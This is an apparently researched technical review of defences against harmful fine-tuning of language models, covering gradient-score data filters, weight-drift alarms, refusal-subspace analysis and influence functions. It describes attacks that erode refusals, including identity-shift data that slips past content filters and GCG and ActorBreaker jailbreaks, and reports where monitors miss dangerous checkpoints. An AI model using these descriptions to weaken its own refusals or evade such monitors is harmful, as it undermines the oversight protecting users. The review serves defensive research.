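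The argument also depends on gradients changing smoothly with the weights, which is not among the listed assumptions. Otherwise, a small difference in weights could greatly change the next update. The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant in the error term either. The main experiments take about 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so nη is about 0.04. The error is therefore small compared with the main term unless the constant is large, which sharp curvature could cause.

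In practice, the procedure computes every score on the original model, before any fine-tuning. The theorem requires an average over the whole run, so it doesn't strictly justify these scores. But scoring on the original model has an advantage over leave-one-out when harmful examples are redundant. Suppose a file contains 100 harmful examples and any ten would be enough to destroy the model's refusals. Removing one would change almost nothing, so leave-one-out would score each as nearly harmless. On the original model, each example still has a gradient that pushes towards "Sure".

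The shortcut works only if the original model is safe. When the researchers computed the scores on models already trained on harmful data, the filter no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones. Recomputing gradients during a run normally makes the approximation more accurate, but in a harmful run it could make this filter worse.

#### Test first, score later

The provider first fine-tunes the model on the customer's whole file and tests the result. If the model passes, the provider releases it without computing any scores. If it fails, the provider scores every example, removes those that score above a threshold, trains again from the original model and repeats the test.

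To choose a threshold, the procedure fits the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, the file probably contains two distinct groups, and the threshold is the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, the procedure removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which would be about 2% of them if the scores followed a bell curve.

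The procedure lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe, and raises it if the model is safe but performs too poorly on the customer's task. After a set number of failed attempts, the provider rejects the job.

In this design, the test of the finished model detects the problem, and the provider uses gradients only to help find the examples to remove. The researchers assume that the test is reliable and exclude attacks that get past it, such as backdoors and harmful instructions in cipher. If the test misses a problem, the provider never computes the gradients.

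#### Results against content filters

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples of one of three kinds. The first kind gives direct answers to harmful requests. The second comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI system into bad behaviour. The third, called identity-shift data, teaches a completely obedient persona but contains no harmful content, like the ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues. The attack success rate was the share of 100 harmful requests that the model replied to without a recognisable refusal.

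| Defence | Direct harmful answers | Provocative conversations | Identity-shift data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation removes examples | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard removes examples | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Provider adds 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| *GradShield* removes examples | 1% | 6% | 1% |

OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard are standard content filters. Llama Guard was nearly good enough on direct harmful answers, given that the original model already had an attack success rate of 4%. The main evidence for using gradients comes from the identity-shift data, where both filters left the model much less safe. Removing examples by gradient score did not make the model worse at summarising dialogues than fine-tuning on the whole file did.

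The experiment shows only that the gradient score beats standard moderation tools. Both content filters look for categories of harmful content, and the identity-shift data contains none. A person reading the data would quickly notice that it teaches the model to obey every instruction, and a language model told to look for this might notice too, but the experiment tested neither.

Another concern is that the score and the test both depend on particular wording. The score measures a shift from "I" to "Sure", and the attack success rate counts replies that lack phrases such as "I cannot". But the models also became safer by a measure that did not depend on particular phrases. GPT-4.1 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and the averages were 1.04 after filtering the direct harmful answers and 1.01 after filtering the identity-shift data.

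The method became less effective as the share of harmful examples in the file grew. With up to 30% harmful data, one round of filtering kept the attack success rate at 2% or below. With 50%, the rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. With 90%, it was 95% after one round and 25% after two. One likely reason is that the threshold picks out unusual examples, and harmful examples aren't unusual at 90%. A provider would still catch the problem, because the finished model would fail its test.

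Each of these files combined an ordinary dataset with a separate set of harmful examples, so the scores were likely to form two groups. Alpaca served only as an example of harmless data with low scores. The experiments therefore don't show how well the procedure would repair a job in which everyday instructions alone had weakened the model's refusals, the problem He and colleagues studied.

Computing the scores took about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning, or an extra 25% for a four-epoch job. A four-epoch job that needs one round of filtering takes up to nine epochs' worth of computing, because the provider trains the model, computes the scores, and then trains the model again. If a customer's model passes the first test, the only extra computing is the test itself.

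### Filtering almost a million examples

The computing resources needed grow quickly with the size of the dataset, especially if a provider wants to store the gradients and compare them with new targets later. For a model with 600 million weights, the gradients of a million examples would fill more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) at two bytes per number.

SimpleLoRIF, the method in *Follow the Gradient*, never forms these full gradients. It adapts a method from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) and works on the network's linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights.

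1. For each token, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors: the input to the layer, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both vectors by fixed random matrices that shrink them to 32 numbers each. Adding up the products over all tokens gives a 32-by-32 table, or 1,024 numbers, in place of a matrix that may have millions of entries. Random projection of this kind preserves dot products on average.
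2. It approximates the table as the product of one column, u, and one row, v. That leaves 64 numbers per layer.
3. To compare two examples, it multiplies u·u′ by v·v′ for each layer and adds up the results. This equals the dot product of the two approximate tables, without the need to rebuild them.

A small example illustrates the last step. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the table has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1), the table has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the results gives 6 + 2 = 8. The shortcut gives u·u′ = 2 and v·v′ = 4, whose product is also 8.

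Reddy and colleagues saved further time by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Gradients are computed backwards from the output, so the calculation can stop after those four. They chose four by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. This accuracy is modest, and the test did not involve safety. In research on activations, the layers most useful for finding safety-degrading data were near the middle of similar models, so the best choice for safety may be different.

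They also dropped the curvature correction that LoRIF and other influence-function methods use, because they needed only to rank examples, not to estimate the size of each one's effect. But the correction can change the ranking too. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and two examples have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). Their dot products with the target are 3 and 2. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, the correction divides the first example's score by ten relative to the second's, and their order reverses. Experiments would be needed to show whether this matters for safety filtering.

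With these savings, Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 data-centre chips. Li and colleagues needed three hours on four older A100s to compute the gradients for He and colleagues' score on Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples. Part of the difference is that SimpleLoRIF used Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth as many weights as the Llama-3.1-8B model in Li and colleagues' test.

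#### SafeTulu

Tulu 3 is a public dataset of 939,343 examples that developers use to turn base models into assistants. Reddy and colleagues grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, into clusters with similar gradients, then compared each Tulu 3 example with them. They deleted the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to the unsafe answers and called the rest SafeTulu.

They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on three alternatives: all of Tulu 3, Tulu 3 with a random fifth removed, and Tulu 3 without the fifth that a language model judged least safe. The judge, Qwen3-8B, rated each example's content from 0 to 5. The researchers then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

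| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random fifth removed | LLM judge removes a fifth | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The reduction of up to 22% in the paper's summary is a relative figure from the Qwen model, whose attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. More than a third of the attacks on it still succeeded. The advantage over the LLM judge is clear for Qwen and the smaller Llama model, but it is less than two standard errors for Olmo and the larger Llama model, so chance could explain it there.

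SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several innocent-looking messages. It reduced the attack's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with training on all of Tulu 3. The models' rates of refusing harmless requests changed by less than 4 points in either direction, so they did not achieve this by refusing more of everything. Their scores on tests of knowledge, maths and programming mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

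The filter's effect depended heavily on how much data it removed. For Llama-3.2-1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% with no filtering to 33.7% when the gradient filter removed 10% of the data and 30.3% when it removed 20%, but rose to 39.0% when it removed 40%. Reddy and colleagues think that by then the filter had no damaging examples left to remove and had begun removing ones that supported safety.

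The LLM judge reached its best result, 35.0%, sooner, when it removed a tenth of the data. At that level, the two filters' results were too close to distinguish, so comparing them only at a fifth exaggerates the judge's weakness. Comparing each filter's best result is fairer, and still favours gradients, at 30.3% against the judge's 35.0%. The judge was also told to rate how unsafe the content was, not whether the example would make a model more compliant. Its instructions were to penalise things such as financial advice without a disclaimer.

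The reversal at 40% means that a fine-tuning provider can't delete the same fraction of every file. The right amount depends on the data, and finding it may require several rounds of training and testing, as in *GradShield*. The SafeTulu evidence also concerns a developer cleaning its own general-purpose data. A customer's file is usually smaller and narrower, so deleting a fifth of it could remove much of what the customer wants the model to learn.

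### What the filter removed

The gradient filter is meant to protect refusals, but it deleted many examples from the safety training data in Tulu 3. It removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two subsets that contain many refusals of harmful requests, compared with 20% of the dataset overall. One of the deleted examples that Reddy and colleagues print is a one-line refusal to help with illegal pornography. Deleting such examples works against the filter's purpose, although Reddy and colleagues don't count how many of the deleted examples were refusals, and the LLM judge removed similar shares of both subsets.

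The earlier work by He and colleagues suggests a cause. SimpleLoRIF scores an example only by its similarity to unsafe answers. But a refusal and an unsafe answer can follow nearly the same request, and a layer's gradient depends partly on its input, which carries information about that request. The two examples may therefore have similar gradients even though they teach opposite responses. Subtracting an example's similarity to refusals is one way to correct for this.

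The evidence on that correction conflicts, though. Reddy and colleagues also filtered Tulu 3 with their own version of the two-sided score, and it did worse than SimpleLoRIF on all four models. With Olmo, it did no better than removing nothing. But the two filters differed in other ways, such as whether they compared examples with one average gradient or with many clusters. The obvious next experiment is to add a refusal term to SimpleLoRIF, or to exempt refusals from deletion, and see whether the models become even safer.

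Reddy and colleagues also looked for what the deleted examples had in common. In one maths subset, examples with a crashed Python program were 1.7 times as common among the deleted examples as among the rest. In another subset, the filter tended to delete simple requests to write a Python function and keep problems that involved calculus. It also tended to delete arithmetic told as a story and keep problems with explicit algebra. The researchers suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance.

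They call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", and that caution is justified. The filter selected the examples by gradient similarity, so a feature common among them may correlate with similarity without affecting safety. Other studies also found different patterns. Li and colleagues, who ranked Alpaca by activations, found that answers in the 1,000 most damaging examples for Llama-3.1 averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. By contrast, the examples SimpleLoRIF deleted were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the eleven main subsets.

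Training experiments could settle which features matter. He et al. changed only the format of 100 answers, retrained the model and measured a large loss of safety. That is much better evidence about lists than a count of how often they appear. Reddy et al. propose testing the crashed programs in a similar way, by deleting only those examples, training on the rest and checking whether the attack success rate falls.

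## The case for tracking how far the weights have drifted

Gradient filters are meant to catch the most damaging training examples. Some researchers think the damage comes mainly from ordinary fine-tuning, which pushes a model slightly towards unsafe behaviour at almost every step until its refusals fail. If so, a provider could remove the worst examples and the model could still lose its refusals from training on the rest of the file. The provider should therefore also track how far the whole run has moved the weights.

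One result from Guo and colleagues supports this. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful answers, then fine-tuned all the weights of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar examples. Attack success rates still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for 100 random examples. But the 100 chosen examples may not have been the safest in the set, because the ranking had no refusal term, and He and colleagues found that such a ranking could be backwards.

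### Danger and safety directions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a different paper from the one on safety tokens, measured drift with the help of reference models. They started from the same chat model that a customer would fine-tune, with weights θ₀. They trained one copy on 3,000 unsafe examples. They trained another to be safer with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Subtracting the starting weights gives two directions:

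danger direction = θ(harmful copy) − θ₀

safety direction = θ(safer copy) − θ₀

They built two danger directions, one from each of the public datasets Aegis and BeaverTails. To check that the danger and safety directions changed safety as their names suggest, they added multiples of each to the original weights of three models. Moving further along either danger direction made all three models less safe, and moving along the safety direction made two of them safer. The third, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was already very safe and responded predictably only to small moves.

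During a fine-tuning run, the danger projection at step t is

(θₜ − θ₀) · v,

where v is the danger direction scaled to length 1. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). A run that moves the weights by (3, 4) has a projection of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A run that moves them by (4, −3) has a projection of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both runs moved the weights a distance of 5, but only the first moved them towards the harmful copy.

The projection adds up the effects of all the steps so far. If each of 1,000 steps contributes 0.006, the total is 6, even though no single step looks unusual. The provider calculates the projection from the actual weights, so it includes the effects of curvature and the optimiser's rescaling, which gradient comparisons made before training leave out. It also needs no test questions. The main extra work is training the reference copies, which the provider does once for each base model.

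### The drift experiments

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They tracked safety by having a separate model score Qwen's answers to harmful questions, with higher scores for safer answers.

In the first part of the run, the danger projection rose quickly from 0 to about 6, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell from 4 to below 1. Wang and colleagues connect this with a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which a model can move without losing much safety. Past its edge, a small further move greatly reduces safety.

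The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. The model moved towards the harmful copy without moving away from the safer one, so a provider that tracked only the safety direction would have noticed almost nothing.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each model once on 5,000 examples from Dolly and once on 5,000 from Alpaca. The danger projections rose throughout all six runs while the safety scores fell. In five runs, safety declined slowly at first and then quickly. It declined more evenly in the sixth, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca.

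More data caused more drift. After fine-tuning on 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B had a projection of about 8 on the BeaverTails direction and a safety score of 3.8. After fine-tuning on 50,000, its projection was about 12 and its safety score was −0.3.

In these experiments, the danger projection rose as models became less safe. But safety fell in every run, so the experiments don't show that the projection stays low when a model remains safe. Anything that grows during training, including the number of steps, would also have risen as safety fell. The steering test is better evidence because it shows that moving along the danger direction is enough to cause harm.

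Format could also inflate the projection. The harmful copy and the models trained on Dolly and Alpaca all learned from written answers to requests, so part of their shared movement may come from learning to write that kind of answer. GSM8K caused the same problem for probe losses. A provider could test this by building a third direction from harmless answers in the same format and checking whether the runs drift equally far along it.

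### Why distance alone is not enough

A simpler monitor would measure only how much the weights have changed, not in which direction. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They evaluated a checkpoint every 10 steps and called it dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. A predictor based on the size of the LoRA weight change missed 50.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16.7% of the safe ones. Training loss did about as badly, missing 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints.

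Their own monitor uses a direction in activation space for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and measures how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along each direction. A predictor trained on those seven numbers missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

They also ran the kind of control that the weight-drift experiments lack, training models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or sensible answers. In one model, the sensible answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. Yet after training on sensible answers, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on dangerous ones. A monitor that measured only the amount of drift could easily have raised a false alarm, but the pattern across the seven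 traits usually distinguished the two kinds of run.

The direction also has to suit a whole run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the total weight change in three misaligned models with a misalignment gradient computed before training. The cosines were only 0.003 to 0.004, lower than for a single first step on harmless chat. The initial gradient applied only near the original weights and poorly predicted where a full run would end. This is a reason to build directions from completed training runs, as Wang and colleagues did.

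### Why the damage might come late

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation for a slow start followed by a rapid decline. They assume that safety depends on a few directions in weight space along which the loss curves sharply. If a run has moved a distance d along them, and λ is the curvature, then

loss of safety ≈ ½λd².

They also assume that the customer's gradient is at first almost perpendicular to those directions, so the first steps do little harm. But the gradient changes as the weights move. If it turns towards the sensitive directions at a steady rate a, then d grows like the distance covered by an accelerating car, as ½at² after training time t. Substituting this gives

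loss of safety ≈ ⅛λa²t⁴.

Halfway to any given point in training, the model has lost only a sixteenth of the safety it will have lost by then. This holds only early in training, before terms the formula omits become important.

The drift experiments don't confirm this mechanism, even though safety did collapse late. The formula implies that movement starts slow and speeds up, but the danger projection of Qwen3-8B rose fastest at the start. The experiments don't refute the mechanism either, because the danger direction may differ from the sensitive directions in the theory.

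Springer and colleagues used their account to score finished runs. They estimated the curvature from gradients on 100 safe answers, then calculated how much of the total weight change lay along sharply curved directions. An advantage of the score is that it needs no harmful reference model. When they trained all the weights of two small models, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, though not the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method. With LoRA, which Microsoft's service uses, the score did not clearly separate the two groups.

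### From the whole run to a single example

If a run becomes unsafe by drifting towards the harmful copy, a training example's contribution to the harm should depend on how far it pushes the model in that direction. Wang and colleagues call their measure of this SQSD, for sample-level quantification of safety degradation.

Let B and A be the two thin matrices that LoRA trains for a given weight matrix. One training step on an example changes them by ΔB and ΔA, so their product changes by approximately

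U = B·ΔA + ΔB·A.

This leaves out ΔB·ΔA, which is tiny when the learning rate is small. For each adapted matrix, the score compares U with the matching parts of the two directions:

score for one matrix = cosine(U, danger direction) − cosine(U, safety direction).

SQSD is the sum over all the adapted matrices. A high value means training on the example moves the model more towards the harmful copy than the safer one.

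The score also has an interpretation in terms of loss. By the approximation introduced at the start, the dot product of an example's update with the danger direction is about η times the difference between the original model's loss on the example and the harmful copy's. The same holds for the safety direction. Without the scaling that turns dot products into cosines, subtracting one from the other gives

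η × (loss under the safer copy − loss under the harmful copy).

So SQSD roughly picks out text on which the harmful copy has a lower loss than the safer copy. The approximation is less reliable here because it assumes that the loss changes linearly across an entire training run. If it were accurate, a provider could skip the gradients and compare the two copies' losses on each example. Wang and colleagues didn't include that score, which takes less compute, in their comparisons.

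The scaling divides each matrix's update by the update's norm. As in He and colleagues' score, this stops short answers from ranking high simply because their gradients are large. Wang and colleagues trace those large gradients to high losses. The first token of an answer is often hard to predict. In a short answer, the early ending is hard to predict too, and there are few other tokens to bring the average loss down. In Dolly, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while those of longer answers were mostly between 1 and 4.

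To test the design, Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly's examples with several versions of the score and took five groups of 1,000, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each group. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Version of the score | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
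| Updates not scaled | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| Danger direction only | 68.4% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Safety direction only | 27.1% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% |

Without scaling, the answers in the top group averaged 12 tokens and did far less damage than those in the third group. The danger direction accounted for most of the result on its own, whereas He and colleagues' ranking of Dolly failed without its refusal term. A direction built from 3,000 examples and a full training run may be less noisy than an average of ten gradients. SQSD depends on the checkpoint at which the provider computes it, although its rankings carried over between some models.

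### What changes inside the model

Weight drift shows that a run is moving towards a harmful model, but not which part of refusing has broken. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked for the answer in the model's activations. In the original model, they identified a small group of directions that produce refusals, which together span a "refusal subspace". They then followed four quantities during training:

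- Alignment is the cosine between the activation on a harmful request and the part of it inside the refusal subspace. This equals the fraction of the activation's length that lies inside.
- Projected magnitude is the length of that part, with the original model set to 1.
- Cone drift is how far the refusal directions themselves have turned. To measure it, they find the directions again in the fine-tuned model. It is 0 if the two subspaces match and 1 if they are perpendicular.
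- Interference is the fraction of a training step's predicted effect on the activation that falls inside the refusal subspace.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all four worsened steadily.

| Checkpoint | Alignment | Projected magnitude | Cone drift | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
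| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

This run has no safe early phase. The attack success rate climbs slightly faster as cone drift grows, rising 6 points as drift went from 0.07 to 0.13 and 10 points as it went from 0.25 to 0.31. This acceleration is much milder than the collapse of Qwen3-8B. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't plainly state what data this run used. Its final figures match those they give for representation fine-tuning, which trains small edits to the activations and leaves the model's weights frozen, so the difference may come from the training method.

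Their best evidence that these changes cause the loss of refusals comes from limiting the changes. During representation fine-tuning, RefusalGuard penalizes edits that move activations within the refusal subspace. A moderate penalty reduced the final cone drift from 0.31 to 0.11 and the attack success rate from 41% to 12%. The score on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772.

Guo and colleagues explain the loss of refusals differently. On their account, the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

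To test it, they took a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. They converted the state after each layer into scores for possible first words. The scores for refusal words rose through the middle and late layers, as they had before fine-tuning, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and went higher.

Next, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. That state feeds almost directly into the choice of the first word, so copying it was nearly certain to restore that choice. Copying earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the switch to compliance happens late.

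A simpler test also supports the routing account. Starting the fine-tuned model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with less safety training, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

The two accounts disagree about how much fine-tuning damages. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri think it displaces the internal structure that produces refusals, and of the five layers they report, layer 16 changed most. Guo and colleagues think that structure largely survives and the problem is in the final layers. But Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compared no layer deeper than 24 in a 32-layer model, so they could not have detected damage in the final layers. Recognising harm and preparing to refuse may also be separate features.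 A model's activations could leave the refusal subspace while still encoding that a request is harmful, which would fit Cao and colleagues' finding that this information survives in models that have stopped refusing.

The disagreement affects where a provider should look. A model could pass a test of whether it still recognises harmful requests and yet fail to refuse them. Measuring weight drift would detect a change anywhere in the weights but wouldn't show where it occurred. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that drift in either weights or activations can lead to harmful answers, so a defence that restrains only one is insufficient.

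### Setting an alarm

A two-phase decline gives a provider time to intervene. In the main Qwen3-8B run, an alarm at a danger projection of 5 would have gone off while the safety score was still at least 4. The provider could have paused the job, tested the model and, if necessary, gone back to an earlier checkpoint. The drift experiments don't address whether that checkpoint would have learned enough of the customer's task.

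The length of the first phase depends on the training settings. Wang and colleagues chose a very low learning rate to get smooth curves, and their run took about 6,250 steps. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high to train all the weights on 100 examples, and refusals collapsed within 25 steps. A provider that measured drift once per epoch would have had only five readings.

As with probe losses, each base model needs its own threshold. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety fairly steadily on Alpaca, so an alarm set to detect a sudden collapse would go off too late. Even for one model, the right threshold may depend on the data. Qwen3-8B's safety began to collapse at a projection of about 6 on Dolly, but after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples the model still had a safety score of 3.8 at a projection of about 8. The comparison is rough because the Dolly projection summarises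 both danger directions, while the Alpaca projection is for the BeaverTails direction only.

The training method also matters. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA runs to full fine-tuning. The monitors still ranked checkpoints well, but they missed about 22% of the dangerous ones because the threshold set on LoRA runs didn't suit full fine-tuning.

A provider could choose thresholds by running trial jobs on each base model with each training method. The trials should include harmless datasets that leave refusals intact, to show how much drift is normal. Crossing even a well-chosen threshold would be weak evidence of the customer's intentions, because harmless data also pushed every model in the drift experiments towards danger. After an alarm, the provider should therefore test the model's behaviour before deciding whether to stop the job.

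## The case for estimating each example's influence

If a test shows that a fine-tuned model has become harmful, the provider may want to know which examples made it behave that way. Deleting those examples and training again might salvage the fine-tuning run, and reading them might show whether the customer meant any harm. With influence estimates, the provider can look for these examples by working back from something the trained model did, whereas the gradient filters described earlier start from harmful answers the provider chose before training.

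Leave-one-out, which *GradShield* also approximates, measures an example's influence directly but needs a new training run for every example in the file. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. Frank Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

### The influence-function formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss on the customer's N examples. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one example, with gradient g, a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves to new weights θ, where the gradient of the average loss and the extra pull εg cancel. Close to θ*, the gradient of the average loss is about H(θ − θ*), so

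H(θ − θ*) + εg ≈ 0, which gives θ − θ* ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Multiplying a change in the weights by H gives the resulting change in slope. Multiplying a change in slope by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the change in the weights that produces it.

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. If h is the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer that the model gave, then

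change in that loss without the example ≈ (1/N) h·H⁻¹g.

A large positive value means that the model would have been less likely to give the harmful answer if it had never trained on the example.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. In a model with one weight and 100 training examples, removing an example whose gradient is 2 moves the weight by 2 ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.002 if the curvature is 10, and by 0.02 if the curvature is 1. When the curvature is high, moving the weight sharply increases the loss on the other examples, so removing one example changes the weight very little.

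Fine-tuning rarely meets the formula's assumptions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that a large network may have many equally good minima, and that developers usually stop training before reaching one. The paper therefore interprets the result more locally, as how the trained model's parameters would change if the example got slightly more weight, with a penalty for moving far or for changing the model's other outputs. Grosse, Bae and colleagues expect the estimate to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training. It may still rank examples usefully, but only retraining can show whether it does.

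### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

No one can compute the full Hessian of a large model. In the earlier example, LoRA trains 262,000 numbers for a single weight matrix. The Hessian for those numbers alone would have about 69 billion entries, and a model has many such matrices. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies the Hessian in several steps.

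1. It treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the weights and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss. This curvature is never negative, so adding a small constant, called damping, makes the matrix safe to invert.
2. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate, much smaller matrix for each layer.
3. Within a layer, it treats the inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. The layer's curvature matrix then becomes a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, about 34 million entries replace about 280 trillion.
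4. The independence assumption misjudges how sharply the loss curves in many directions. EK-FAC keeps the directions from step 3 but measures the curvature along each of them afresh.

Without the last step, the method is called K-FAC. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared such approximations on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave more accurate influence scores, and most of the error came from the misjudged curvatures that step 4 corrects. The retraining experiments below show that it is less clear whether the correction matters as much for language models.

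### Leaving the curvature out

The crudest approximation replaces H with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. H⁻¹g then equals g, and the influence formula reduces to h·g, apart from the constant. The filters described earlier rely on this gradient similarity, and SimpleLoRIF drops the curvature in the same way.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, arrived at the same dot product by following the training run itself. Each step that uses an example lowers the loss on a probe by about η g·h. Their method, TracIn, adds up these contributions:

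TracIn score = sum of η g·h over every step that used the example,

with both gradients recomputed at each step. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

Replaying every step takes too long for a large model, so the practical version adds up g·h at a few saved checkpoints. In the digits experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

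TracIn divides the change in loss during training among the training examples, while influence functions estimate what would have happened without a given example. The two methods can give different results for duplicates. If a file contains ten copies of a harmful example, a leave-one-out estimate gives each copy little influence because the other nine remain, whereas TracIn credits each copy for its own training steps. TracIn is therefore more useful to a provider that wants to find all ten.

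### Some bad advice does more damage than the rest

Paulo and colleagues found that rankings by loss and length predicted very little. Those rankings were baselines in a larger test of influence scores on the same bad-advice files. OLMo 3 7B answered each of the 44 test questions ten times. The judge model rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned before fine-tuning. After OLMo was trained for one epoch on the bad career advice, the judge rated about 45% as misaligned.

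To score the training examples, they needed a gradient for misaligned behaviour in general. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was from the average for the same question, then summed the weighted gradients. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, which cancels what they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. The refusal term used by He and colleagues served a similar purpose.

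They then used several filters, each removing a fifth of the file, and retrained. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained 12 models for each filter, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. The comparison was WildGuard, a content filter that rates how harmful requests and answers are.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
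| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | About 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | No significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | About 47% |

The influence scores picked out the most damaging examples better than WildGuard did. The pattern was similar for bad advice about cars and education. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature correction added little here. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant.

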